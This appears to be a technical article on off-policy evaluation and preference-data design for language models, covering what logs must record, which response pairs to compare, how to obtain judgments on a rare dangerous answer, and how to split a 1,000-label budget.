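Even well-designed data can become useless if the log omits the wrong details. A released log merges cases when it drops the details that distinguish them. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that the log identifies a policy's value, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, exactly when cases merged with each other have the same *evaluation weights*. An evaluation weight is the target policy's probability for an action divided by the logging policy's.

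For example, suppose a logging policy gives adults and children answer A or B with equal probability, and the log doesn't record age. Each answer has an average rating of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always gives A treats both groups the same, so the log determines its value, 0.5. But if half the users are adults, a policy that gives adults A and children B could have any value from 0 to 1, because each group might rate the answer it gets 1 and the other answer 0, or the reverse. More records without ages would not narrow that range.

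What the log should record therefore depends on which policies someone will want to evaluate. For a language model, both probabilities in the weight depend on the exact response and the full prompt, including any system prompt and earlier turns. The log should also record the response's probability under the logging policy, or the model version and sampling settings needed to recompute it. It has to include any cutoff such as top-p, because a cutoff changes these probabilities. Recording which judge gave each label and how many responses a filter removed would let evaluators use the methods for raters who disagree and compute a valid limit on the rate of harmful answers.

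Keeping all this can conflict with privacy. A developer who already has a list of policies to evaluate can replace the users' details in the log with a label that groups cases by their weights. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the least detailed log that still works. When exact grouping would need too many labels, they use an algorithm that merges cases with similar weights. On 24 tasks from KuaiRec, a video-recommendation dataset, adding at most 64 labels per record cut the average width of the worst-case bounds by a median of 93%. A developer who hasn't trained the new policy yet can't compute its weights, so must keep the original text.

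### Choosing which pairs to compare

New comparisons often narrow the bounds most when they link groups of responses that the log leaves unconnected. In the LLM-jp-4 log, two more well-placed comparisons per prompt would link all four responses.

Comparing H with an answer other than the best one can be more informative. If A beats H 98% of the time, 100 direct comparisons would measure the gap between them with a standard error of about 0.73. With 100 comparisons of B and H, the standard error for their gap is 0.46, and estimating the gap between A and B adds little error if the log already has plenty of comparisons of the two. The indirect estimate is more accurate because results near 100% give little information about the size of a gap. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, though, so a few direct comparisons of A and H are worth collecting as a check.

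Researchers have proposed several ways to automate such choices. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one for offline data, called Sim-OPRL. The method first learns from the log how the environment behaves. It then finds the policies that could still be optimal, given the preferences so far, and simulates the two whose outcomes would be hardest to rank. An expert compares the simulated outcomes. This focuses the questions on what would change the decision and avoids situations the log barely covers. In a sepsis simulation, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Picking the most uncertain pairs from the log took 642, and a method that could try treatments in the simulator took 75.

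Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a similar point about confidence intervals. Suppose the reward gap between two responses lies between 0.5 and 4.5 for one pair, and between −0.4 and 0.8 for another. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so we already know which response is better. Their method therefore queries the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. In an example with 100 unrelated pairs, where one pair has a gap of 0.1 and the rest have a gap of 1, their method needs on the order of 200 labels, compared with 10,000 for a method that shrinks every interval equally.

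Learning only the order of H and A can be enough for H, since a reward model that ranks H no higher than A keeps H rare. For other purposes, the size of the gap matters. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose pairs by their effect on the trained policy's overall performance. In their simulations, choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly and barely improved with more labels.

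Active selection of pairs does not always work better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared the two in on-policy DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave little or no gain in win rate, including on harmlessness, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its selection methods produced clearly better models than fixed rules did.

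The negative result covers only one selection rule, which favors pairs with a large estimated reward gap. This rule is nearly the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. All of these methods for language models also require someone to supply the candidates. If every candidate comes from a model that gives H once in a million tries, H will rarely be among the candidates, whatever the selection rule.

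### Getting judgments on dangerous responses

Someone therefore has to show H to a judge deliberately. Collecting ratings from real users would mean giving them dangerous advice, and some would probably rate it highly because it sounds confident. A pharmacist can compare H with B on paper without exposing any patient to H. But Zhao and Jun note that medical labels may need expert knowledge and careful judgment, which makes them expensive and hard to collect at scale.

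Other kinds of harmful response could distress the judges or are dangerous to write down, such as a complete recipe for a weapon, which could leak from the dataset. Developers can limit these risks by using few examples, warning judges what they will see, and replacing the operational details with a description. The judges' label then applies to the description, and developers have to assume that it also applies to the full response, which is often a safe assumption.

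Synthetic examples can replace much of the rest. Pace and colleagues suggest asking medical experts about simulated cases so that nobody has to share patients' records. For the medicine question, a pharmacist could write several versions of H, or a less safe model could generate them. A written rule, such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose", can rank thousands of pairs without a person reading each one.

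How the examples are written affects what the fit recovers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not hold if one response in a pair is an edited version of the other. The easiest way to write H is to change the dose in A, so it makes sense to include some versions of H written from scratch. Samples from the trained model are also needed, because synthetic comparisons can't show how often it gives H or whether its dangerous answers resemble the pharmacist's.

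### How to spend 1,000 labels

*More Data or Better Data?* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) treats how to divide a budget between ways of collecting data as a decision problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons of A with B and can afford 1,000 more labels. B would win 95% of comparisons with H, but the developer doesn't know this yet. The table shows 95% intervals for the two reward gaps, and the range of probabilities that policies fitted to those gaps could give H at β = 1.

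| New labels | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and H | Probability of H after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 to 1.14 | Anything | 0 to just below 1 |
| 1,000 of A with B | 0.90 to 1.10 | Anything | 0 to just below 1 |
| 900 of A with B, 100 of B with H | 0.90 to 1.10 | 2.0 to 3.8 | 0.000011 to 0.000064 |
| 1,000 of B with H | 0.86 to 1.14 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 0.000020 to 0.000034 |

Using every label on A and B slightly improves the estimate of a well-known gap and leaves H unconstrained. Moving 100 labels to H barely reduces precision on A and B, and limits the probability of H to less than one in 15,000. The next 900 labels on H narrow that range much less than the first 100.

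If B wins even one comparison with H, we can be 95% confident that H's reward is at most 2.9 above B's, which at β = 1 limits the probability of H to 0.9%. At β = 0.1, one win would still allow almost any probability, but ten straight wins would lower the limit to less than one in a billion. Because so few comparisons are needed, few judges have to read dangerous answers.

The criterion used by Han and colleagues divides the labels similarly. In the medicine example, with the reference policy's probabilities and H compared only with B, it assigns about 6% of the labels to H, because H is rare and so has little effect on average performance. A developer who cares more about preventing H than about average performance would give H a larger share.

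Sampling 1,000 ordinary pairs from the reference policy would be a poor substitute, because only about two would contain H, and there is a 14% chance that none would.

All of these plans require someone to have already thought of H. The developer could instead use the 1,000 labels to check the trained model's own answers to the medicine question. If none were harmful, the developer could be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the model's answers to that question are harmful in any way, including ways nobody had imagined. This limits the rate of H much less tightly than 100 targeted comparisons do, but those comparisons don't limit the rate of other dangerous answers, such as recommending a fatal combination of two medicines.
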